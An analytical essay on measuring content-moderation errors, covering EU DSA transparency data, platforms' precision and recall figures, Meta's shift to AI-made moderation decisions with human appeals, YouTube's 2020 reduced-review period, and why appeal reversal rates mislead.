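The most important omission is the cases where reviewers disagree with the classifier. Adding a field to the statements wouldn't capture them, because a platform files a statement only when it restricts something. In the million-post example, reviewers uphold 4,154 of the 22,340 flags. Those removals produce statements, but the 18,186 rejected flags produce none. If another platform's classifier flagged only those 4,154 posts and its reviewers approved every flag without reading the post, the two platforms' entries could look identical.

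The term "partly automated" is also unclear. Meta's software removed the Colombian police cartoon because it matched an image that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank. Companies might disagree on whether such a removal is fully automated, because nobody looked at the post, or partly automated, because a person had once judged the image.

### Reports that contradict the database

The new template made it much easier to compare platforms' reports with their statements. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them for eight large social media platforms, using the 630 million statements the platforms filed in the second half of 2025.

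Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its statements as partly automated decisions on content that software had not detected, while its report gave very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation. Almost all concerned synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and X supposedly dealt with practically every item on the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible, as do I.

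The totals don't match either. The next table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its own rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
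| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Different ways of counting may explain some of the gaps, and the researchers could not tell which source was more accurate. But counting rules can hardly explain X's result. Since the database opened, X has filed statements only about illegal content, so the database has no record of the posts X removes under its own rules.

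Late filing makes the database less useful for following events as they happen. The median delay between a decision and its statement was about 31 days at X and 18 at TikTok, although the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay".

### Error rates that can't be compared

The reports now include figures for accuracy, precision and recall, but the platforms seem to have measured them on very different collections of content, so researchers may not be able to compare the figures across platforms.

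We can check this, because accuracy depends on how common violations are. If all three figures come from the same set of items, then

share of items that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

The expression in square brackets is the number of mistakes, misses plus wrong flags, per item that breaks the rules. The last column of the table applies the formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

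| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads only | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
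| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook's recall (52%) may be lower than TikTok's (93.8%) simply because Facebook used a more realistic test. If 96% of the items in TikTok's set broke the rules, software that removed everything would have had a precision of 96%, and TikTok's 97.6% is only slightly better than that. Such a set probably consists mostly of content that the platform had already picked out as suspicious. Its recall would then leave out violations that nobody had flagged or reported, much as the classifier in the coded-language example appeared to catch 98% of violations when it really caught 80%.

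Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because a classifier with 94% precision and 95% recall must have an accuracy of at least 89.6%. They may be averages over countries or types of content. YouTube's recall of 0.15% seems too low to describe its whole system. YouTube's software may rarely remove anything without a person involved, or YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way.

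Figures by language are even scarcer. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave figures by neither language nor country. Figures by country are a poor substitute because someone in Germany may post in Arabic or Turkish. Researchers could check whether moderation works worse in Maltese than in French on Facebook and Instagram, but only for automatic removals.

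### Statements that explain little

Brandes, an independent researcher, tested whether the text of a statement fills the gaps, using 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms and all but two from 2 November 2026. A language model graded them against ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, such as what rule the platform applied and how someone could challenge the result. Brandes then checked the grades.

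All 25 records named the platform that had made the decision and showed whether the decision was automated. But 18 contained no text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during the work. The only explanation that was clear under both readings concerned a browser extension that requested two permissions it didn't use. Another platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty".

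None of the 25 included instructions for challenging the decision, but the database has no field for that information, and the law requires it only in the notice sent to the user. Brandes did not see those notices, so some users may have received better explanations. The sample is also small and gives Reddit the same weight as a national marketplace. It can show that empty explanations get into the database, but not how common they are among billions of statements.

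Vague statements make it hard to answer even simple questions about moderation. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament election of June 2024. In their risk assessments, platforms had described measures such as closer monitoring and dedicated teams. The researchers examined 1.58 billion statements that the eight platforms filed between March and October, and found no meaningful change in how much content the platforms restricted or how quickly.

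The researchers also examined eight sudden spikes and could link only one to the elections. In that case, on 11 September, LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after people had posted them. The researchers could make the connection because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to elections. When TikTok suspended accounts en masse in May, its descriptions were too generic to show whether the suspensions were related to the election.

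The platforms may have acted in ways the study didn't detect. Extra staff might have prevented problems without leading to more removals, and platforms might have filed election cases under a general label. Across the eight platforms, an average of 41% of recent statements used a single catch-all category, compared with 43% when the database was new. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields. Some entries were clearly wrong, including about 12,000 in which TikTok appeared to have moderated content before it was published.

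Platforms may not be entirely to blame for the vagueness. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) examined whether the database's 17 categories fit platforms' actual rules. They used GPT-4.1, a large language model, to match 447 policy documents from 31 services with the categories. The catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms received 21% of the matches, more than any other category.

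That number is weak evidence, because when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers, only 30% of the model's category choices matched the researcher's. The list of categories is better evidence. Its catch-all includes age restrictions and prohibited goods, which also have their own categories. Because every breach of a specific rule also breaches the platform's terms, a company can choose the vague label without saying anything false. Some decisions, such as closing a shop because the seller failed an identity check, don't fit any category well.

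However, Ranucci and colleagues overstate how dominant the catch-all category is. They cite an estimate by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) that more than 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's terms. That estimate measures how often platforms base decisions on their own rules rather than the law. A statement can rely on the platform's rules and still name a specific category, such as violence.

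### Meta's figure of less than 0.1%

Companies also publish figures that no law requires. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people had produced on Facebook and Instagram. This figure is the product of two others:

share of all content wrongly removed = share of content removed × share of removals that are wrong.

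Because Meta removed less than 1% of content, mistaken removals would be a small share of all content even if many of the removals were mistakes. Their number could still be large, since 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million.

Meta also published the more useful figure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were still wrong.

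Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label a sample of removed content as violating or not, sometimes with two people labelling each item and a third settling disagreements. This is much better than counting appeals, because it also covers removals that nobody appealed. But the labellers apply the same rules as the reviewers, and if both misunderstand a dialect, the mistake counts as a correct removal. Labellers may also know that everything in the sample was removed, which could make them more inclined to agree, as flags did in the experiments on overreliance.

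An overall precision figure also hides differences between rules. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million items for spam, 92% of them correctly, and 8 million for violence and incitement, 60% of them correctly. Overall precision would be 91%, even though 40% of the removals for violence and incitement were wrong. Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm to estimate its total number of mistakes, so it already has figures that would show whether this is happening.

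None of these figures separates removals made by software alone from those a reviewer upheld. Instagram's EU report gives a precision of 97% for automatic removals, well above the worldwide figure for all removals in the third quarter of 2025. Reviewers may make more mistakes than the software, moderation may be better in Europe, or the two measurements may differ in some other way. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because only the first would undermine the case for human review.

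### Checks from outside

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's audit with its reports, statements and risk assessment. It found that platforms used accuracy measures that are not equivalent, such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". The paper treats inconsistencies as reasons to investigate rather than as measurements of bad moderation. An auditor could confirm that a company had published every required indicator without establishing that the indicators were right, which would require judging a sample of posts again.

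The European Commission has pursued platforms over transparency, but mostly not over their disclosures about flags and reviews. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes the Commission's cases up to that point. The proceedings against X, opened in December 2023, covered illegal content, the system for reporting it and researchers' access to data. Those against TikTok and Meta concerned designs that might harm children or encourage addiction. The paper's descriptions of these cases don't mention error rates for flags or reviewers.

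Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison cite figures that the Commission published in February 2026. Over two years, users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The figures aren't broken down by company, so nobody can use them to check what a particular platform reports.

With a breakdown, they could. The three Meta employees show that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals:

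share of removals that are wrong ≥ (1 − e) × successful appeals ÷ removals,

where e is the share of successful appeals that did not correct a real mistake, for instance because the platform restored a post as a favour. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them. At least 4.7% of its removals were wrong if every reversal was justified, and the platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not.

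This works even though people who appeal are unusual. If few users appeal, the minimum is low but still valid. However, the appeals must concern the same million removals, and a low number proves nothing because a platform can reduce it by refusing appeals. The other obstacle is that the DSA requires platforms to report afterwards how they did, but not to set a target. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on Meta's records.

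### Reasons for withholding detail

Privacy is the best reason to withhold some information from the public. A removed post may contain a medical photograph or a private accusation, and publishing it would repeat the harm. The database therefore leaves out the content, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was correct. As a compromise, Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers access to platforms' data under controlled conditions. In 2025, however, Tessa, Amram and colleagues described request forms that were hard to find, restrictive criteria, and slow, vague replies.

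Privacy is a poor reason for withholding totals, because the number of flags on Polish-language posts that Facebook's reviewers rejected last month, for example, would identify nobody. Snapchat's more practical explanation for its missing language figures is that it generally doesn't track the language of content. Tracking it would mean analysing users' posts further, but a platform could do this for just a sample.

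Platforms also have to guard against evasion. A scammer who could see a classifier's score would keep rewording an advertisement until it fell below the threshold. This risk justifies keeping current scores, thresholds and lists of blocked terms secret, but not how long reviewers spent on each post or how many wrong flags they upheld six months ago. Recall by language is a harder case. Publishing a very low figure might attract abusers to that language, but it would also give the people already receiving the abuse evidence to demand better protection.

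To measure a precision of about 90% to within three percentage points, a platform needs to check about 385 removals. Doing this for ten rules in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 92,400 checks. If two people judged every post, each at 100 posts an hour, the pace Tonneau and colleagues assumed for careful review, the work would take about 1,850 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Meta or TikTok could easily afford this even twice a year, but it could burden a small platform. Some combinations of rule and language also won't have 385 removals to check.

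Counting rejected flags should cost even less, because a platform that trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions already stores them.

Another reason, which companies have less incentive to publicize, is that precise figures can be used against them. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison acknowledge that a company required to publish a target will be tempted to choose one so generous that it can't miss. They suggest requiring the company to publish the target its own managers use and to explain any change. That seems sensible, although a regulator would need access to internal documents to check that the published target matched the internal one.

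## Whether AI should decide alone, with people kept for appeals

Under Meta's plan, software decides whether a post breaks the rules, and a person gets involved only in serious cases or, for some decisions, after a user appeals. Users are better off only if the software makes fewer mistakes than the old classifier and reviewer made together, or if appeals correct enough of its mistakes.

### Meta's plan and its first results

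In March 2026 Meta said it would move much of its repetitive and fast-changing review work to newer AI systems over the next few years. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but would not necessarily decide appeals against the removal of a single post.

Meta published several early results:

- **Stolen logins:** The AI stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught.
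- **Impersonation:** User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- **Sexual solicitation:** The AI caught twice as much rule-breaking content as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- **Scam advertisements:** One system recognised a fake sporting goods shop from its real logo, very low prices and odd web address. In a broader test, it cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

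Only the solicitation result compares AI with people on both wrong removals and missed violations. Meta didn't say how many honest messages the system blocked while stopping the 5,000 scam attempts. The fall in reports of celebrity impersonation doesn't show whether the system also removed parody accounts. None of the results concerns hate speech, satire or war footage, where critics of automation expect the most trouble.

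Meta had been making similar claims for a year. In spring 2025 it said that language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. By the third quarter it had named one such area, celebrity impersonation, where a language model had done better than its existing automation and human review.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) also announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated this. It also reported that spam removals had dropped from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter. A platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision will make half as many wrongful removals, even if its judgement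 hasn't improved. The spam figures aren't limited to the United States, so they don't show how much of the reduction in mistakes there came from removing fewer posts.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta's more recent claim is harder to dismiss because, in tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average while also finding 10% more violations.

What "13% fewer mistakes" means depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose people reviewing a set of posts correctly remove 900, wrongly remove 100 and miss another 100 that break the rules. An AI that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 990 and miss 10. The table shows three ways it could also make 13% fewer mistakes.

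| What falls by 13% | Wrong removals by people | Wrong removals by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The number of wrong removals | 100 | 87 |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 100 | 94 |
| Wrong removals and missed violations together | 100 | 164 |

In the last row, Meta's claim is true even though the AI removes 64% more harmless posts than people do. Meta's wording, "when enforcing against violating content", fits the first two rows better, but Meta could make its claim more credible by publishing the underlying counts.

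The test must also be large enough. If people are wrong in 10% of removals and the AI in 8.7%, a test needs about 7,900 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta can easily collect that many in English, but it would need as many in every other language to find out whether the improvement holds there. As the earlier example of uneven results showed, an average improvement of 13% can include languages where the AI is much worse.

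Meta uses its most experienced reviewers as the standard for which answers are right, and heise reports that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If experienced reviewers tend to misread some kind of joke, a model that has learned from them will misread it too, and its answer will be scored as correct. An ordinary reviewer who understood the joke would be marked wrong for disagreeing.

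The comparison also depends on which human reviewers the AI is measured against. A contractor who reviews four posts a minute sets a much lower standard than three people judging each post independently. Outperforming the contractors may be enough for Meta to justify the switch, since they are the people the AI will replace, but it wouldn't show that AI is better than careful human review.

It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The company gave the same two figures in June and November, and in November it attributed them to its latest tests. The Decoder reports that Meta had meanwhile told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. A result for one model wouldn't necessarily hold for the other.

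Taken at face value, Meta's figures suggest a modest gain. The most natural reading is that the AI would correctly remove 10% more posts and wrongly remove 13% fewer. In the million-post example, the classifier and reviewers together correctly removed 2,160 posts a day and wrongly removed 1,994. With those improvements, the AI would correctly remove 2,376 and wrongly remove 1,735. About 42% of its removals would still be mistakes, compared with 48% before.

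### Other comparisons of language models with people

Research outside Meta suggests that whether AI should decide alone depends heavily on the rule being enforced. In the studies already described, language models did well at checking facts and spotting inappropriate promotions on TikTok, but much worse at judging sexually suggestive videos and hateful tweets.

This fits Meta's choice of examples. Whether a shop is fake or an account belongs to a celebrity is a question of fact, and models can compare many more signals than a reviewer has time to check. For such rules, there is already a good case for letting AI decide alone, and having a person review every decision probably leads to more fraud. It is much harder to say what better performance would be on hate speech, where trained annotators often disagree.

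Models have improved quickly, and some of these results come from models at least a generation behind the latest. I expect the gap to keep closing. That makes it more important to know how a platform tests each new model, because the platform has to justify removing the reviewer separately for each rule and language, and again when the model changes.

### What Meta's employees describe

Employees who spoke to the Guardian in November 2026 gave a much worse account than the test results suggest. According to Harrison Dupré, they said that the AI often removes harmless posts because it misses nuance, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. One said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help. Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

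Meta rejects this account. It cited the 13% and 10% figures, said that users can appeal, and called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless.

The employees are well placed to know whether a team still exists, but less so to judge the overall error rate, because they mostly see cases that went wrong. Their complaint about fixing mistakes is therefore the more worrying one. Meta's test results don't address it, since a test of first decisions can't show how well appeals work.

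The one outside count comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the numbers are tiny for platforms of this size and could have risen because more people had heard of the group. They justify little more than asking Meta for its own figures on disabled accounts.

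A Reuters investigation in August 2026, often mentioned alongside these complaints, is mostly about other work. It described Project OT, in which Meta explored cutting some teams by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises internal data showing that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% in the same data.

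In May, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of cuts planned for November. In July he told staff that AI agents had not improved as fast as he had expected. Meta confirmed that the project existed. It said the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams, and that these scenarios always included moving people to other jobs, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

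This shows that Meta recently overestimated how soon AI could take over work other than moderation. That is some reason to want independent evidence for its claims this time, although none of this measures how well AI moderates posts.

In March Meta announced an AI support assistant that helps people with account problems, including finding out why a post was removed and how to appeal. It usually replies within five seconds. In June hackers exploited Meta's AI support tool to get into high-profile Instagram accounts, including a dormant one that had belonged to the Obama White House. An assistant that can restore access to accounts helps people whom Meta has locked out by mistake, but thieves can also use it to take over accounts. If AI also controls access to appeals, its mistakes can keep a case from reaching the person who is supposed to correct them.

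### YouTube's experiment in 2020

In March 2020 YouTube sent much of its review workforce home because of the pandemic, leaving too few reviewers to check everything. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

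The earlier figures in the next table come from YouTube's reports, as cited by Tubefilter, a news site about online video. The figures for the latest quarter shown come from Google, YouTube's owner. The percentages are approximate, partly because some appeals concern videos removed in the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Share of removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated, as a share of removals |
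|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | About 112,000 | 1.9% | About 25,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 2.7% | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 2.9% | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter, shown in March 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 5.1% | 72,000 | 15% | 0.8% |

The first row comes from Tubefilter (2020) and needs some caution because Google later corrected its counts of appeals and reinstated videos for that quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The two middle rows come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the last comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

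In the first full quarter with fewer reviewers, YouTube's video removals nearly doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The change was largest where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

The share of appeals that succeeded doubled, which suggests that the software made more mistakes alone than software and reviewers had made working together. But the size of the increase is very uncertain. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed that quarter, so if those reinstatements were justified, at least about 1.4% of removals were wrong. If removals that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the figure would be about 50%. The true error rate must be between the two, and is probably nearer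 1.4%, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal.

YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to users losing their channels, for videos removed without human review. This must have saved many channels, but it also gave users who lost a video less reason to appeal, so more wrongful removals may have gone uncontested.

The same post contains perhaps the best published evidence of what YouTube's reviewers had been doing. According to the post, they normally clear millions of videos every quarter that the software has flagged. When much of that review stopped, removals rose by 5.3 million. The two numbers are similar in size, but this doesn't prove that most of the additional removals were mistakes, because uploads may also have risen and YouTube had set its software to catch more potential violations.

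By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people, Tubefilter reported. He was judging the classifiers of 2020, and it would be a mistake to apply his conclusion to the language models of 2026. But a platform that loses its reviewers still has to raise its thresholds and miss more violations, or keep them low and remove more harmless posts, unless its models are good enough to make up for the missing people.

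### How much appeals can correct

A person can check a post before it is removed or on appeal afterwards, but appeals cover far fewer posts. In the million-post example, reviewers reject nine in ten wrong flags before the posts are removed. An appeal happens only if the post's owner notices the removal, believes they can win and makes the effort to appeal.

Suppose the improved AI wrongly removes 1,735 posts a day, and people who handle appeals restore nine in ten of the harmless posts that come before them. The number restored is

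wrong removals × share of their owners who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

If only 3% of the owners appeal, about the rate for all removals at YouTube in 2020, the platform restores 47 posts a day. Users whose posts were wrongly removed surely appeal more often, but even if 30% do, the platform restores 468 a day and leaves 1,267 down.

The AI still leaves fewer mistakes than the old pipeline in this example, because it started with fewer and both systems allow appeals. But in another language, the AI might make 50% more wrongful removals than the old pipeline did, or 2,991 a day. To reduce that to the 1,994 that the old pipeline made before any appeals, 37% of the wronged users would have to appeal. Appeals are therefore a weak protection against an inaccurate system, though they can correct mistakes left by an accurate one.

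Appeals also come late. The delay matters little for a family photograph, but a video of an airstrike restored two weeks later has missed most of its audience. Some people never appeal because they don't understand the notice, are afraid of drawing attention or assume that no one will read their appeal.

Keeping people only for appeals also worsens the problem of selective labels. They would see only the removals that users contest, whereas reviewers used to see at least the borderline posts, both those removed and those left up. Meta says it will keep monitoring every model after deployment. That monitoring would have to include posts the AI judged harmless, because their owners will not appeal those decisions.

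### When the law requires a person

European law is stricter about complaints than about first decisions. Under the DSA, a platform may remove a post without human involvement if it discloses the automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right covers some missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

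A platform could try to meet the requirement that qualified staff supervise these decisions in at least three ways:

- A reviewer reads each complaint and decides it.
- The AI proposes a decision, and a reviewer confirms or changes it.
- The AI decides, while staff check a sample and handle unusual cases.

The first clearly complies. The second formally complies, but all the evidence on overreliance applies to it. A reviewer who sees that the AI has found a violation twice, once at removal and once on appeal, may need considerable confidence to disagree. Whether the third is lawful depends on whether "supervision" means supervising the system or each decision, a doubt the Verfassungsblog analysis raised.

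If Article 20 had applied to the Al-Shifa case, Meta could not lawfully have rejected the appeal based only on a classifier score. But it protects only users in the EU.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing one comment is unlikely to qualify, but losing an account that someone needs to run a business might. European regulators' guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful, in much the same sense as the policies that Green examined, so that companies can't avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything.

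Britain changed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule banned these decisions except in a few circumstances, such as when the person had consented. The new one generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. It could apply to moderation, since a platform that disables an account over political or religious posts may well be processing such data.

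The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Meta says people remain central to its approach because they write the rules and train the models, but that would probably not meet the test, which concerns the individual decision. In practice, the reform moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. Meta is making much the same change, and Green's objection applies to both, since the burden falls on people who have already been harmed.

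What would make the involvement meaningful is partly a question of design. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of presenting an uncertain prediction to the person who has to decide. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the model's estimated probability. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives a probability of 50%. If the organisation sets the limit at 0.5, every prediction with a probability between about 11% and 89% counts as uncertain. With selective abstention, the system then hides the prediction, and the person decides unaided. With selective friction, the system shows it with a yellow warning.

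They argue that friction is the safer choice under British discrimination law. Models tend to be less certain about groups with less training data, so abstention would send members of those groups through a different and often slower process than everyone else. They acknowledge that whether friction leads to better decisions is an open question.

Their examples are credit and the risk of reoffending, which both require predicting the future. Nobody can check today whether a borrower will default next year, so a loan officer has no better access to the answer than the model does. A moderator, however, can read the post and the user's explanation. Human review is therefore more useful for appeals than for credit scores, and users may be glad to be sent to a person. But the argument about delay still holds. If a platform's AI has low confidence in its decisions on most posts in a Palestinian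 dialect, speakers of that dialect will wait longest for an answer, particularly when few reviewers understand them.

### Why reversal rates are a poor measure of error

The share of appeals that succeed depends as much on who appeals as on how many mistakes there are. It is one of the few numbers that outsiders can get, and platforms, regulators and journalists often treat it as a sign of how often moderation goes wrong.

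Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and decides every appeal correctly.

| Wronged users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Appeals | Posts restored | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 48 | 30 | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 210 | 30 | 14% |
| 3% | 2% | 21 | 3 | 14% |

In every row, one removal in ten is wrong. The first two platforms restore the same number of posts, though one appears to lose most of its appeals and the other very few. The last two have the same reversal rate, but one restores ten times as many posts as the other.

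A field experiment on Reddit shows how a change in procedure can have this effect. In *AppealMod*, Atreja et al. (2023) worked with the moderators of r/pics, a very large picture-sharing community. For four months, the system asked a random half of the users who appealed against a ban to give more information before a moderator would see the appeal. Many gave up, so moderators saw only about 30% of the original appeals in that group, but they granted roughly as many as in the other. The reversal rate among appeals that moderators read was therefore more than three times as high as in the other group, although the community had not changed how it banned people.

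The extra questions seem to have filtered out mainly hopeless appeals, including most of the abusive ones, which helps volunteers with little time. The same result may not hold on every platform. A form that discourages trolls on an English-language forum could also discourage people writing in a second language, and a company that wanted fewer appeals could easily make its form longer.

In YouTube's later figures, one measure of moderation improved while another got slightly worse. In the quarter that Google was showing in March 2025, 15% of appeals succeeded, down from 25% in early 2020. But users appealed almost twice as large a share of removals, so YouTube reinstated 0.8% of removed videos, up from 0.7%.

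Facebook's experience in 2020 is the clearest warning against relying on appeals to correct AI's mistakes. Its removals of hate speech more than doubled in the second quarter, to 22.5 million, partly because it had extended its tools to more languages. Successful appeals fell from 2.3 million to 12,600, according to a press report reproduced in the Hungarian government's *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*. They fell because Facebook lacked the staff to handle appeals, and in some cases didn't handle them at all. YouTube put extra people on appeals in the same months, and its reinstatements quadrupled.

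The same caution applies to the Commission's figure that platforms reversed about 30% of contested decisions. It doesn't mean that 30% of removals were wrong, and a drop to 20% next year wouldn't mean that the error rate was falling.

Outside bodies see an even less typical selection of cases. The Oversight Board picks a small number that raise difficult or important questions, so the share in which it disagrees with Meta is weak evidence about ordinary removals. The Board is more useful for finding faults that affect many posts, as it did with the Colombian cartoon. It is now reviewing how Meta disables accounts, which Meta says is a first for the Board. The review is well timed because appeals against disabled accounts are among the few decisions that Meta's plan explicitly reserves for people.

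Article 21 of the DSA also lets users in the EU take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. These bodies can't force a platform to accept their decisions. Users have to know the bodies exist and care enough to pursue a case, often after the platform has already rejected a complaint. A high reversal rate would be evidence that platforms' own appeals miss some clear mistakes, but default decisions would have to be counted separately first. If a platform doesn't supply the post and the body finds for the user by default, the reversal shows only that the platform failed to cooperate, not whether the post broke a rule.

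Reversal rates are more useful for comparing similar cases. When nearly every appeal over one image succeeds, someone should check that image's entry in the bank. Someone should also investigate when the rate suddenly jumps for one rule or language and the appeals process hasn't changed. At the end of 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A rise in successful appeals is one way to notice such a fault early.

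To measure how often the AI is wrong, a platform has to check a random sample of the AI's decisions, including those nobody appealed. Meta already does this for removals in general. If it published separate results for decisions that the new AI made alone, broken down by language, the dispute with its employees would be much easier to settle. However, Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If similar models make the decisions and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes, and a post that both misjudge will never be counted as an error. People would still have to label enough of each sample, without seeing the AI's verdict, to find out how often that happens.
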